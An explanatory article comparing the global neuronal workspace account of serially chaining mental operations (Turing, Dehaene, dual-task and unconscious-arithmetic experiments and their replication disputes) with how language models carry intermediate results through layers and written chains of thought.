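# Serial chaining of mental operations in the global workspace and multi-step reasoning in language models

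## The brain as a slow serial machine, and models that write out their steps

Global neuronal workspace theory is a cognitive neuroscience account of how the brain makes a single piece of information available to many of its parts at once. It bears on the old puzzle of why the brain, which runs a vast number of processes in parallel, works slowly and one step at a time when each mental step needs the result of the one before. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, now solve multi-step problems too, often by writing out the steps before they answer. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether brains and language models share an organisation.

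To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 mentally, a person adds 4 and 17, keeps the 21 in mind, doubles it to get 42, and adds 7 to get 49. Each of these three calculations is an elementary operation, a single mental or computational step. The numbers 21 and 42 are intermediate results, which one operation produces and a later one uses. Chaining means performing operations in sequence, with later ones depending on the results of earlier ones. A language model that shows its working writes out the same steps as 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, and 42 + 7 = 49.

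The similarity between the two performances on the page settles very little about how each was produced. The brain has to carry the 21 from the process that added to the process that doubles, and it has to select doubling, not the final addition, as the next step. The question is whether anything in the model does the same job. The sum comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Claude models by their developer, Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 straight after the equals sign, with no written steps. A model might therefore chain operations silently or through its own text, and the two need separate treatment.

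### The workspace

Most of what a brain does, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, takes no deliberate effort. Workspace theorists assign each of these jobs to a module, a specialised processor that works largely on its own and in parallel with the others. This arrangement is fast, but one module's results are not automatically available to the others.

Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace model in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). As Dehaene (2026) summarised it in a lecture at the Collège de France, only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output to the global workspace, a store of limited capacity that broadcasts the content to all the other processors. Someone who reads the numeral 17 can say it aloud, write it down, judge whether it is larger than 5, or add 4 to it. Because the workspace makes the visual module's result available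 to all the processes behind these activities, the module does not need a separate connection to each one.

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, turned Baars's psychological model into a hypothesis about neurons. They distinguished two computational spaces. One contains specialised processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. The other is the workspace, a single network of heavily interconnected neurons whose long axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signal) reach distant regions of the brain. They proposed that workspace neurons become active in effortful tasks, when the specialised processors do not suffice, and then call up some processors and suppress others. This selection matters for chaining because it helps determine which processor operates next, which displaying the workspace's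 contents would not do on its own.

In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) listed three findings that a theory of consciousness has to explain: much processing happens without consciousness, attention is a precondition for consciousness, and some tasks require consciousness. They counted keeping information in mind over time and combining operations in a new way among these tasks. Computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 involves both. An adult may know each of the small sums by heart, but hardly anyone has memorised the whole expression, so the person has to combine familiar operations in a new sequence and remember the 21 between steps. In 2001 this was still a generalisation from scattered findings; experiments on chained arithmetic later tested it more directly.

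In a more recent statement of the theory, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe a bottleneck that can attend to one representation at a time. They give the example of viewers who are concentrating on something else and fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. They also cite three or four slots as the usual estimate for human working memory. The two figures do not openly conflict, but reconciling them takes some work. A person who is adding 4 and 17 must also remember that "× 2 + 7" is still to come. When discussing language models, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that one might count the contents of a workspace as a single "state of mind" with several facets. On that reading, the limit of one thing at a time applies to what is being worked on, and other things can be held in the meantime.

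The theory is about access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when a person can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Whether it also feels like something to have that information is the question of phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache believe that a full account of access consciousness will dissolve this question, many philosophers disagree, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. The comparison here is only functional. It concerns how a brain and a model pass results from step to step, which can be studied without deciding who is right.

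### Turing's person with squared paper

The idea that complicated thought consists of small steps in series is older than global workspace theory and language models. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to know which numbers can be calculated by finite means, so he described a person (a "computer", in the usage of the time) calculating on paper divided into squares. What the person does at any moment depends only on the symbols they are observing and their "state of mind". They can observe only a limited number of symbols at once, and only a finite number of states of mind need to be taken into account.

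Turing then split the work into "simple operations", so elementary that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one operation, the person may change one symbol or move to a nearby square, and may also change state of mind. Not every act of recognition is simple in this sense. A reader can recognise "Theorem 12" at a glance, but recognising a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper takes a chain of operations, because the reader has to compare the number with the one in the margin figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Some of what the person writes belongs to the answer, and the rest is rough notes to "assist the memory".

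Later in the paper, Turing describes a variation in which the person does only one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything. The work can still go on if the person leaves a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note. In Turing's argument, the note takes the place of the state of mind. Together with the symbols already on the paper, it completely determines how far the calculation has got.

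Seventy years later, in his 2006 lecture course *Putting neurons in culture*, Dehaene read Turing's description as a set of postulates about the human brain. Mental objects are discrete and symbolic, and only one is in awareness at a time. The brain has a limited set of elementary operations, which run without awareness, and people do anything more complicated by consciously executing a series of them.

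Some of this is Dehaene's own contribution. Turing's machine scans one square at a time, and he described it as, so to speak, directly aware of only the symbol on that square. But when he justified the machine by comparing it to a person, he allowed the person to observe several symbols at once, up to the fixed bound. He also did not claim that the simple operations are unconscious. His aim was mathematical, and he described his arguments about what people can compute as appeals to intuition, so his 1936 paper is not evidence for the workspace theorists' serial picture, although the picture originated there.

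Dehaene's evidence was that when people perform complex calculations, the sum of the durations of the elementary operations predicts their response time well, once one allows for branching points. He concluded that in some tasks that require conscious effort, the human brain behaves as a "very slow serial machine", with a central stage that can only perform operations one after another. He also acknowledged that the comparison with a computer has limits. Face recognition is effortless for people but was, at the time, among the hardest things to capture in an algorithm, while 357 × 456 is hard for people and trivial for a computer. People also differ from computers in how they compare numbers. To decide whether a two-digit number is larger than 65, a program could look at the first digit and, in most cases, stop there. People slow down steadily as the number gets closer to 65, as if they were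 weighing two quantities against each other. Dehaene therefore considered the Turing machine a poor description of the brain's basic processors, but possibly a good description of the narrow level at which conscious operations follow one another.

That leaves a gap to bridge, since the processors deal in graded quantities and Turing's machine deals in symbols. Dehaene took the reason for bridging it from John von Neumann, who had pointed out that in a long calculation small errors add up and later steps amplify the early ones. If the result of the first addition were "roughly 21", doubling it would double the error. A chain of any length needs clean intermediate results. For the mechanism Dehaene went back to Turing, this time to a method from wartime codebreaking. One gives each piece of evidence *I* a weight in favour of a hypothesis *A*,

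weight of *I* = log [ P(*I* if *A* is true) / P(*I* if *A* is false) ],

adds the weights to an initial bias as the evidence comes in, and decides when the total reaches a preset boundary. Up to that point the quantity is continuous and noisy; afterwards there is a definite decision to pass on. On Dehaene's hypothesis each step of a conscious calculation has this form. A network in the frontal and parietal lobes recruits a set of specialised processors, accumulates what they deliver until it can settle on one category, and broadcasts the outcome, which the next step can then use.

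The scheme was hypothetical, and Dehaene closed with a list of open questions, including how the brain manages to "pipe" the result of one operation into another. The scheme also differs from Turing's, in which a person keeps intermediate results on paper. Dehaene's person has no paper, so the workspace must both store the results and read them.

### Tokens, layers and written steps

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. For each position, it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads from this vector and adds something to it. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position, as Gurnee and colleagues explain. At the top, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every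 token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction of the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

The numbers 4, 17, 2 and 7 are at different positions, so the model could not begin the sum if it processed each position in isolation. Attention connects them. It lets a layer bring in information from earlier positions, weighted by its relevance to the current one. Dehaene and Naccache remark that all past tokens are equally and jointly available to attention, however far back they are, which is not at all how human memory works.

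Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so an early layer cannot use what a late layer has computed. In the brain, loops between regions of the cortex, and between cortex and thalamus, keep the content of the workspace active. Dehaene and Naccache count this among the main differences between the brain and the model, but they name two things that reduce it. Successive layers carry out steps in series, so depth in the network may play the part that time plays in the brain. The model's output also becomes input, because after each pass the system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

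Their opinion carries some weight because they developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, but they were also involved in the research. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* records that the company invited the two to comment and that their exchanges with its researchers prompted some of the later experiments. They also have an obvious interest in seeing a theory of the brain confirmed in a machine. They were impressed that a small part of the model's internal activity, which Gurnee and colleagues named the J-space, behaves in several respects like a workspace although nobody designed it to.

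The route through the output is visible to people. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes as text before its answer. In the example, the model produces the token for 21 at the end of one forward pass, and 21 then becomes part of the input. When the model later writes 42, its lowest layers can start from 21, whereas before they had only 4 and 17. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. An ordinary model may write out a few steps when a user asks for them, but a reasoning model does so by default and may go on for pages, trying an approach, checking it and dropping it.

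A model that writes out its steps is more like Turing's forgetful worker, who does one step, leaves a note and starts afresh from the paper, than like a person doing the sum in their head. The person must hold 21 in working memory, which has very little room, and the next thought may push it out. The model's 21 stays in the text with the 4, the 17 and every other token so far, and attention can reach all of them at once. Writing out steps doesn't require the model to pass its results through a narrow common channel, so if it has such a channel, training must have produced it.

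## Chaining two operations compared with doing two operations

A person who adds 2 to 4 and then judges whether the result is larger than 5 performs two operations, and so does a person who adds 2 to 4 and judges whether some other number, say 8, is larger than 5. The second person can do the operations in either order, and in principle the brain could run them at the same time. The first person has to do the addition first, because the number to be judged, 6, is its result.

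If *f* adds two to a number and *g* compares a number with five, then *f*(4) and *g*(8) are an unrelated pair, while *g*(*f*(4)) is a chained pair. Both pairs use the same operations, but chaining also needs a mechanism that carries the 6 from *f* to *g* and keeps *g* from working on the wrong number in the meantime. Workspace theory is a theory of this mechanism, so an experiment testing the theory has to separate the difficulty of passing on a result from the difficulty of doing two operations.

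An experiment on chaining also has to rule out that participants have stopped chaining. After enough practice, a participant asked to add two and compare the result with five may simply remember that 4 goes with the answer "larger". Participants can also replace both operations with a single comparison, since *n* + 2 is larger than five exactly when *n* is larger than three. Chaining, memory and the shortcut all lead to the same correct answers, so researchers have to tell them apart by response times, errors and what interferes with performance.

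Practice also changes what counts as a single operation. Children learning to add often count up by ones and only later recall the sum from memory, a contrast that Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) take as their starting point in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*. Adults seem to recall sums even when not asked to. For example, people who have just seen the digits 5 and 3 are slow to say that 8 was not one of them. But Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) argue in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* that adults sometimes count so quickly that researchers mistake it for recall, though others dispute this. If Uittenhove and colleagues are right, even "add two" consists of smaller steps. The experiments on chaining require only that an adult can perform it as a unit.

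### Add two, then compare with five

In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) tested whether people do two operations in series. Participants saw a digit, added two to it (or subtracted two), and then compared the result with five, as in the example.

Over four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene used four methods. Chronometric analysis uses response times to infer the possible stages of a process. In the cued-response method, participants must answer at a signal, even if they haven't finished, so that the experimenter can examine the process partway through. In the priming method, the experimenter presents another stimulus before the one participants respond to and measures whether it helps or hinders their response. The last method was a forced choice about digits that participants could not consciously see.

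Processing was roughly sequential, but the comparison appeared to start before the arithmetic was complete, and at first it used the digit on the screen instead of the result of the arithmetic. The table shows where this matters when the instruction is to add two. It leaves out 5, and also 3, because adding two to 3 gives exactly 5.

| Digit shown | Digit plus two | Correct answer | Answer if one compares the digit itself |
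|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | smaller | smaller |
| 2 | 4 | smaller | smaller |
| 4 | 6 | larger | **smaller** |
| 6 | 8 | larger | larger |
| 7 | 9 | larger | larger |

For most digits, starting the comparison before the addition finishes does no harm, because the digit and the sum are on the same side of five. The exception is 4, which becomes 6. Evidence for "smaller" builds up during the addition, and the evidence for "larger" from the 6 must then outweigh it. With subtraction, the exception is 6, which becomes 4. A strictly serial machine would not have this problem, because it would not start comparing until the addition was finished. Sackur and Dehaene therefore concluded that people carry out the two operations partly in parallel, even though they should do them in series.

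The leak is also evidence against the shortcut and against memorised answers, because someone who compared 4 with three, or who just remembered the answer, would have no reason to be drawn towards "smaller". It is less clear what starts early. The scheduled comparison may start too soon. Or a person who is set to compare numbers with five may, out of habit, compare any number they see, while the scheduled comparison still starts on time. Two processes overlap in both cases, but only a scheduled comparison that started too soon would be a fault in the sequencing itself.

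The result is easier to reconcile with a theory that calls the brain a serial machine if we take broadcasting literally. The 4 has to enter the workspace before anything can add two to it. Once there, it is available to every processor, including one ready to compare, so broadcasting by itself would produce this mistake. To get the right order, something must also delay the comparison or direct the 6 to it, and this evidence suggests that the human mechanism for doing so is imperfect.

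### The cost of passing a result on

People who do two quick tasks in a row are slower on the second, even when the tasks are unrelated. This delay alone could make a chained task slow. To separate it from any effect of chaining, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared pairs of speeded tasks in which the second depended on a result from the first with pairs in which it did not. In both experiments, chaining added time beyond the ordinary dual-task delay.

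In the second experiment, just moving attention to another place between two independent tasks slowed the second response by 47 milliseconds. If chained trials involved more of these moves than independent ones, the extra delay would look like an effect of chaining. The samples were also small (13 and 19 people, judging by the degrees of freedom), although the slowdown from chaining appeared twice.

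Chaining raised the average response time and also made response times more variable. Some difficulties only raise the average. For instance, people are slower to compare a number with another when it is written as a word instead of a digit, but their times are no more variable, as if the word added a fixed delay at the start. A step whose own duration changes from trial to trial increases both the average and the spread. The build-up of evidence that Dehaene proposed for each step of a conscious calculation would have this effect, and so would occasionally losing the intermediate result and having to work it out again. We cannot tell from response times alone which of these happens, but both involve passing a result from one operation to the next, which simply doing two operations in a row does not require.

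### Operations on digits that people do not see

Sackur and Dehaene also claimed that their participants could carry out each operation on digits they did not consciously see, but could not chain the operations.

Dehaene and colleagues had already shown in 1998 that people can compare unseen digits with five. When participants classify a visible number as larger or smaller than five, they are faster and more accurate if a masked number shown just before it is on the same side of five, even though they cannot detect the masked number. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, which reviews this work, describes the effect as very robust and observed by many laboratories. The effect is weaker for numbers that participants have not practised responding to. In *Subliminal number priming within and across the visual and auditory modalities*, Kouider and Dehaene (2009) found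 that priming by such numbers reached significance only when they pooled all four of their experiments. Part of the effect may therefore depend on training with particular digits, but they think not all of it does.

Van Opstal, de Lange and Dehaene (2011) argued in *Rapid parallel semantic processing of numbers without awareness* that several unseen numbers can also have an effect at once. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* covers studies in which people combined the meanings of two unseen numbers. Integration here means forming a new representation from two or more unconscious ones. This differs from chaining, though the two are easily confused. Adding 8 and 7 is one operation on two numbers, and a chain begins only when another operation has to use the result, 15.

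Even so, chaining needs to be defined carefully. Dehaene and colleagues explain the masked-number effect by proposing that participants consciously prepare a chain of processes from the instructions and then apply it unconsciously to the masked number. The steps are recognising the digit, comparing it with five and preparing to press a key, and each uses the result of the one before. If people can carry out that sequence on a digit they don't see, then not every sequence needs consciousness. Sackur and Dehaene's participants failed at a more specific task, in which they had to intercept the result of one central operation and pass it to another that would otherwise work on the digit itself. A plausible difference is that the route from comparison to key press is already set up when the digit appears, while the route from addition to comparison has to compete with a more direct one. But participants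 also knew in advance that they had to add and then compare, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't set up that route.

A test of unconscious chaining also has to examine digits like 4, where ignoring the addition leads to the wrong answer. Someone who ignored the addition and compared the unseen digit directly with five would still answer correctly for four of the five digits in the table, so good overall performance would not show that they had chained the two operations.

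### Subtraction without awareness

Three years later, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) claimed in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* to have found the kind of calculation that Sackur and Dehaene had not found. They used continuous flash suppression, which shows a stimulus to one eye and rapidly changing coloured shapes to the other. The shapes dominate what the person sees and can keep the stimulus out of awareness for seconds, while older masking methods allow only a brief flash. Sklar and colleagues thought that earlier experiments might have failed because they gave unconscious processes too little time.

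Sklar and colleagues showed participants equations such as 9 − 3 − 4 = in this way, then presented a visible number to read aloud. Participants who had solved the equation should say 2 faster than another number. This would be real chaining, because the second subtraction needs the 6 from 9 − 3. Participants did read the right answer faster after subtractions, both when the equations were displayed for 1,700 or 2,000 milliseconds (*p* = 0.001) and when they were displayed for 1,000 or 1,300 milliseconds (*p* = 0.027). The advantage was about 15 to 20 milliseconds. Additions such as 3 + 1 + 4 produced no effect with the longer displays, although people find them easier than subtractions when they can see them. Sklar and colleagues first suggested that participants solved the additions sooner and that the answers had faded by the time the number appeared, but the shorter displays produced no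 effect either.

They did find an effect of addition in a later experiment with a different task. Participants judged visible statements such as 9 + 6 = 15 after an unseen 8 + 7, and made errors on 3.2% of trials when the sums matched and 4.4% when they did not. But 8 + 7 is a single sum that most adults know by heart, so only the three-number equations bear on chaining.

Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, obtained the original data and reproduced the published figures. They then used a statistical model that allows for differences between target numbers as well as between participants, since some numbers are quicker to say than others. They reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For subtractions with long displays, a model with a priming effect predicted the data 2.15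 times better than one without, but by the usual convention a factor under 3 is too weak to favour either model. When they analysed additions and subtractions together, the model without priming predicted the data 5.28 times better, and there was no good evidence that subtraction works unconsciously and addition does not.

When one number primes another, the effect is normally strongest when the two are the same and shrinks as the distance between them grows. An unconscious 2 should therefore make it easier to say 3 than to say 5. Moors and Hesselmann found no such gradient, and the model that included distance did about 15 times worse than the best one. This is probably their most damaging result, because it concerns the content of the supposed answer and not just the size of the effect.

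They also tried to tell from single response times whether the visible number had matched the solution. Their two classifiers were right 53.1% and 50.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But response times vary so much that even a real effect of 15 milliseconds would be almost undetectable in a single trial. The result is evidence against the strong claim that people *solve* the equations, since people who solved them on most trials should show a clearer effect, but it is only weak evidence against a small or occasional effect.

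The main replication, by Karpinski, Yale and Briggs (2016), reported on 94 participants and found unconscious addition but no unconscious subtraction, the reverse of the original pattern. According to Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), Moors and Hesselmann asked for those data too and noticed a problem. Andrew Karpinski had divided by the wrong number of trials when computing average response times. With the error corrected, neither operation had an effect (*p* = 0.92 for addition, 0.82 for subtraction), and he retracted the paper. *A direct replication* (Karpinski, Briggs and Yale, 2019) then reported weak evidence of unconscious subtraction, with displays of 1,300 milliseconds and again 94 participants.

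Ran Hassin, the senior researcher on the original study, told Retraction Watch that the 2019 paper was a republication of the retracted one, so data from the same 94 people appear to have led to three different conclusions, one of them because of a mistake. The change from no subtraction effect to a weak one suggests that the result depends on how the data are processed, as one would expect if the effect is absent or near the limit of what such an experiment can detect. The 2019 paper is not a simple failure to replicate, though people sometimes count the earlier version as one, and it provides too little evidence to overturn the older view.

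A finding on simpler sums also failed to replicate. Ric and Muller reported that people can add two small unseen numbers, but FORRT's *Unconscious addition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat the study, by Tal and Mudrik. Tal and Mudrik (2024) describe a wider pattern in which newer experiments with more statistical power did not reproduce several well-known findings of complex unconscious integration, including one of Mudrik's own on objects and scenes. The finding that people can unconsciously compare a single number with five has held up far better. Other laboratories still cannot reliably reproduce any result showing two chained operations on unseen numbers.

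### Choosing the unaware participants afterwards

To make sure that participants did not see the equations, Sklar and colleagues excluded anyone who reported some awareness of them or who did better than chance on forced choices about them in a separate block of trials. David Shanks has criticised this practice because of regression to the mean, in a paper that Moors and Hesselmann cite.

A score on such a block is partly a matter of luck. Some people who could see a little will guess badly and score at chance, and the rule then keeps them as "unaware". If scores behave in the usual bell-shaped way, the best estimate of a person's true accuracy is

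estimated true accuracy = group average + *r* × (score − group average),

where *r* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose the whole group's true accuracy averages 55% and *r* is 0.4. A participant who scores exactly 50% then has an estimated true accuracy of 55 + 0.4 × (50 − 55) = 53%. A group of such people would look perfectly unaware on the test that selected them and would do better than chance if they took it again. Their small remaining awareness might be enough to produce a small priming effect.

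Checking the selected group's average on the same block does not help, because the selection has already removed the high scores. Even after this selection, the remaining participants in the experiment with shorter displays scored above chance as a group (*p* < 0.01), although none did so individually by the test that Sklar and colleagues applied.

Sklar and colleagues partly addressed this problem in the same paper. They plotted each person's priming effect against their awareness score and estimated that a person who performed exactly at chance would still show about 15 milliseconds of priming with long displays and 20 with short ones. The same luck in the scores can distort this estimate, because it flattens the fitted line. If priming really grows with awareness, a flattened line can show priming at zero awareness where there is none. But in the experiment with short displays, people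 with higher awareness scores showed less priming (a correlation of −0.39). We would expect the opposite if a handful of people who could see the equations had created the whole effect. The selection problem is therefore a good reason not to trust the result, but no one has shown that it explains the result.

A better procedure would select participants using one block and measure their awareness using another, or would keep all participants and model the noise in their scores.

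### What a missing effect can prove

Weak evidence for unconscious chaining does not establish that chaining needs consciousness. Sackur and Dehaene's evidence for that is also a negative result. Their participants did not chain operations unconsciously, but they might have failed to do so for several reasons.

*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* offers the most serious alternative, which is that an unseen digit may provide too little evidence for the addition to reach its threshold. People would then have the same machinery for chaining whether or not they see the digit, but on unseen trials it would stall at the first step. They could still do better than chance on each operation alone, because even a slight lean towards one answer helps in a forced choice, whereas a chain needs a result definite enough to pass on.

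To illustrate how large the problem could be, suppose an unseen digit lets a person perform an operation properly on 10% of trials, and they guess between two answers on the rest. They will be right 55% of the time, which an experimenter can detect with several hundred trials. If the two operations of a chain succeed independently of each other, both will succeed on only 1% of trials, and accuracy will be 50.5%. An effect ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many trials to detect, so an ordinary experiment would miss chaining even if it happened. The problem is smaller if some glimpses of the digit are better than others, because the two operations will then tend to succeed together, and failing to detect chaining will be stronger evidence against it.

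The duration of an unconscious activation might matter as well as its strength. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2009) said that most unconscious activations are brief, though they can reach even the motor system and respond to a person's instructions and strategies. An unconscious 6 might therefore fade before the comparison could use it. In *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (2020), Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill built a similar limit into a simulation with artificial neurons, restricting how far unconscious information spreads and how long it lasts.

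Bayesian analysis partly addresses this by distinguishing data that favour "no effect" from data too weak to support any conclusion. Tal and Mudrik note that some recent failed replications did this. But even strong Bayesian evidence against priming applies only to the display, task and measure used. It doesn't show whether priming was absent because participants lacked awareness or because the signal was too weak or too brief.

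To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need seen and unseen digits that people can add to equally well, perhaps by making the seen ones faint. If participants could then chain only with the digits they saw, weak evidence would no longer explain the difference. Workspace theorists might answer that they do not predict such a separation, since on their account a signal strong and stable enough to pass on has entered the workspace, which makes it conscious. That may be so, but then the finding that people cannot chain unseen digits supports the claim that a chain needs a strong, lasting intermediate result, and the claim that it also needs consciousness comes from the theory.

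## What the brain can do only one step at a time

Fan and colleagues measured the slowdown from chaining on top of a delay that occurs even between unrelated tasks, called the psychological refractory period. Suppose a person presses a key with one hand to say whether a tone is high or low, and a key with the other hand to say whether a number they see is larger than 45. If the number appears a second after the tone, the person responds to it at the usual speed. If it appears a twentieth of a second after the tone, the response takes much longer, even though the two tasks use different senses and different hands. According to *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, the delay also occurs with tasks that involve working memory or mental rotation.

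Unlike the operations in a chain, these two tasks don't depend on each other's results. If people still do them one after the other, the reason must be how the brain works or how people choose to do the tasks.

### A queue for the central stage

The standard explanation, which Dehaene credited in his 2006 lecture to Pashler's 1984 work, divides each task into three stages. The person identifies the stimulus in the perceptual stage (P), chooses a response in the central stage (C), and makes it in the motor stage (M). The perceptual and motor stages of one task can overlap with any stage of another, but the central stage is a bottleneck that can handle only one task at a time. The central stage of task 2 therefore can't start until that of task 1 has finished.

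If *t* is the interval between the two stimuli, and RT2 is the response time to stimulus 2, counted from the moment it appears, then

RT2 = max(P2, P1 + C1 − *t*) + C2 + M2.

Central work on task 2 starts only when both the person has identified stimulus 2 and task 1 has left the central stage. Identifying stimulus 2 takes P2. Task 1 leaves the central stage P1 + C1 after stimulus 1, which is P1 + C1 − *t* after stimulus 2.

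Suppose that in both tasks P takes 100 milliseconds, C takes 200 and M takes 100, so either task alone takes 400. If stimulus 2 comes 50 milliseconds after stimulus 1, the person identifies it 100 milliseconds later, but task 1 occupies the central stage until 100 + 200 − 50 = 250 milliseconds after stimulus 2. The response to stimulus 2 therefore takes 250 + 200 + 100 = 550 milliseconds, of which 150 are spent waiting. If stimulus 2 comes 400 milliseconds after stimulus 1, task 1 has left the central stage, and the response takes the normal 400.

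| Interval *t* | Central stage of task 2 starts, after stimulus 2 | RT2 | Response 2, counted from stimulus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 300 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 550 ms | 600 ms |
| 200 ms | 100 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms |
| 400 ms | 100 ms | 400 ms | 800 ms |

Showing stimulus 2 up to 200 milliseconds after stimulus 1 does not delay the response to stimulus 2, because the person would have spent that time waiting anyway.

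### Which stage has to wait

Experimenters can use the wait to find out which stage a difficulty affects. Suppose spelling a number out as a word adds 50 milliseconds to P2. At *t* = 50 the response still takes 550 milliseconds, because the extra reading finishes before the central stage is free. But a longer C2 delays the response by the full amount at every interval. If the difficulty is in task 1, a longer P1 or C1 also delays the response to task 2 when the interval is short, but a longer M1 does not.

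In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) applied this logic to the number and tone tasks. One group of participants did the number task first, and another did it second. They made the number task harder by spelling out the number, choosing one within 12 of 45, or asking for two taps instead of one. The table shows how much each change slowed people. Short intervals are up to 350 milliseconds, and long ones are at least 600.

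| Change to the number task | Number response when it comes first | Tone response that follows, short intervals | Number response when it comes second, short intervals | Number response when it comes second, long intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word instead of digits | 74 ms | 87 ms | no significant effect | 68 ms |
| Number close to 45 | 91 ms | 100 ms | 86 ms | 92 ms |
| Two taps | 175 ms | no significant effect | 255 ms | 215 ms |

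The wait absorbs the extra time needed to read a word, which places this effect in the perceptual stage. The second tap never delays the tone task, so it belongs to the motor stage. The wait never absorbs the extra time needed for a close comparison, which also delays whatever comes next, as expected of an effect in the central stage.

In a separate experiment with only the number task, the second tap added 249 milliseconds to the average response time but changed the standard deviation by only 1.4 milliseconds. A close comparison added only 41 milliseconds to the average but 19 to the standard deviation. The stage that other tasks have to wait for is therefore also the one that varies most in duration. Sigman and Dehaene concluded that the bottleneck is the accumulation of noisy evidence up to a boundary, the process for which Dehaene had borrowed Turing's codebreaking method. They estimated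 that this stage also takes most of the time, about 550 milliseconds in the easiest version of the task, compared with 180 for perception and movement together.

Queuing does not explain why people responded more slowly to whichever task came first, even when the two stimuli were a full second apart. They took 756 milliseconds to judge the number when it came first and 678 when it came second, and for the tone the times were 720 and 518. A delay caused by queuing would depend on the interval between the stimuli, and this one did not. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, then ran an experiment in which participants were also uncertain about the tasks to come, and found evidence that people actively prepare for a task in addition to queuing. This preparation matters for chaining because queuing makes operations run one at a time but doesn't determine which one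 runs next.

### Following the wait through the brain

Response times show only when a task ends. In the same 2006 lecture, Dehaene described an experiment in which he and Sigman recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people compared a number with 45 and then judged a tone. The tone came 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. People responded to the tone 990 milliseconds into the trial when it came with the number, and 1,042 milliseconds into the trial when it came 300 milliseconds later. The later tone delayed the response by only 52 milliseconds because the response would have had to wait for most of the 300 milliseconds anyway. Moving the tone from 900 to 1,200 milliseconds after the number delayed the response by 260 milliseconds.

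An early wave called the N1, which reflects hearing the tone, came at the same time after the tone at every interval. A later and more widespread wave, the P3, was late whenever the response was late. The N1 was a little weaker while people were still busy with the number, so the number task had some effect on perception. Using a brain scanner, Sigman and Dehaene found the same kind of delay in a network of parietal and frontal regions, much of which was active in both tasks. Activity in these regions came later when the tasks overlapped, but it was no stronger.

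A stimulus that has to wait may also be missed. When two targets flash within about half a second of each other, people often miss the second one, an effect called the attentional blink. In *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012) tested whether the same bottleneck causes both the delay and the blink. On their account, the waiting stimulus leaves a fading trace in a sensory store. The person responds late if the central stage becomes free before the trace fades, and otherwise does not report the stimulus.

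Participants judged the pitch of a tone and then responded to a Y or a Z, which appeared in a rapid stream of other letters 100 to 900 milliseconds after the tone. With identical stimuli, they sometimes responded late to the letter and sometimes not at all. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, showed that visual areas processed the letter the same way in both cases and distinguished it from the other letters. Frontal activity after 350 milliseconds was delayed when the response was late and absent when there was no response.

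The MEG results come from only ten people. All 18 participants with usable behavioural data showed the refractory delay, but six rarely missed the letter, and Marti and colleagues left them out of the MEG analysis. The researchers also counted a letter as missed whenever a participant did not respond to it, although someone might see a letter and not respond.

Other findings make it doubtful that one queue explains the attentional blink in general. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* reports a strong blink between two sounds and between two images, but no significant blink between a sound and an image. A central stage that serves all the senses should produce a blink there too. In the 2012 experiment, having to respond quickly to the tone may have kept the central stage busier. If targets wait in one queue, a longer first task should also lengthen the wait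 and cause more missed targets. But Spalek, Lagroix and Di Lollo (2021), in *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, argue that a harder first target does not enlarge the blink, and that it seemed to in earlier work because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

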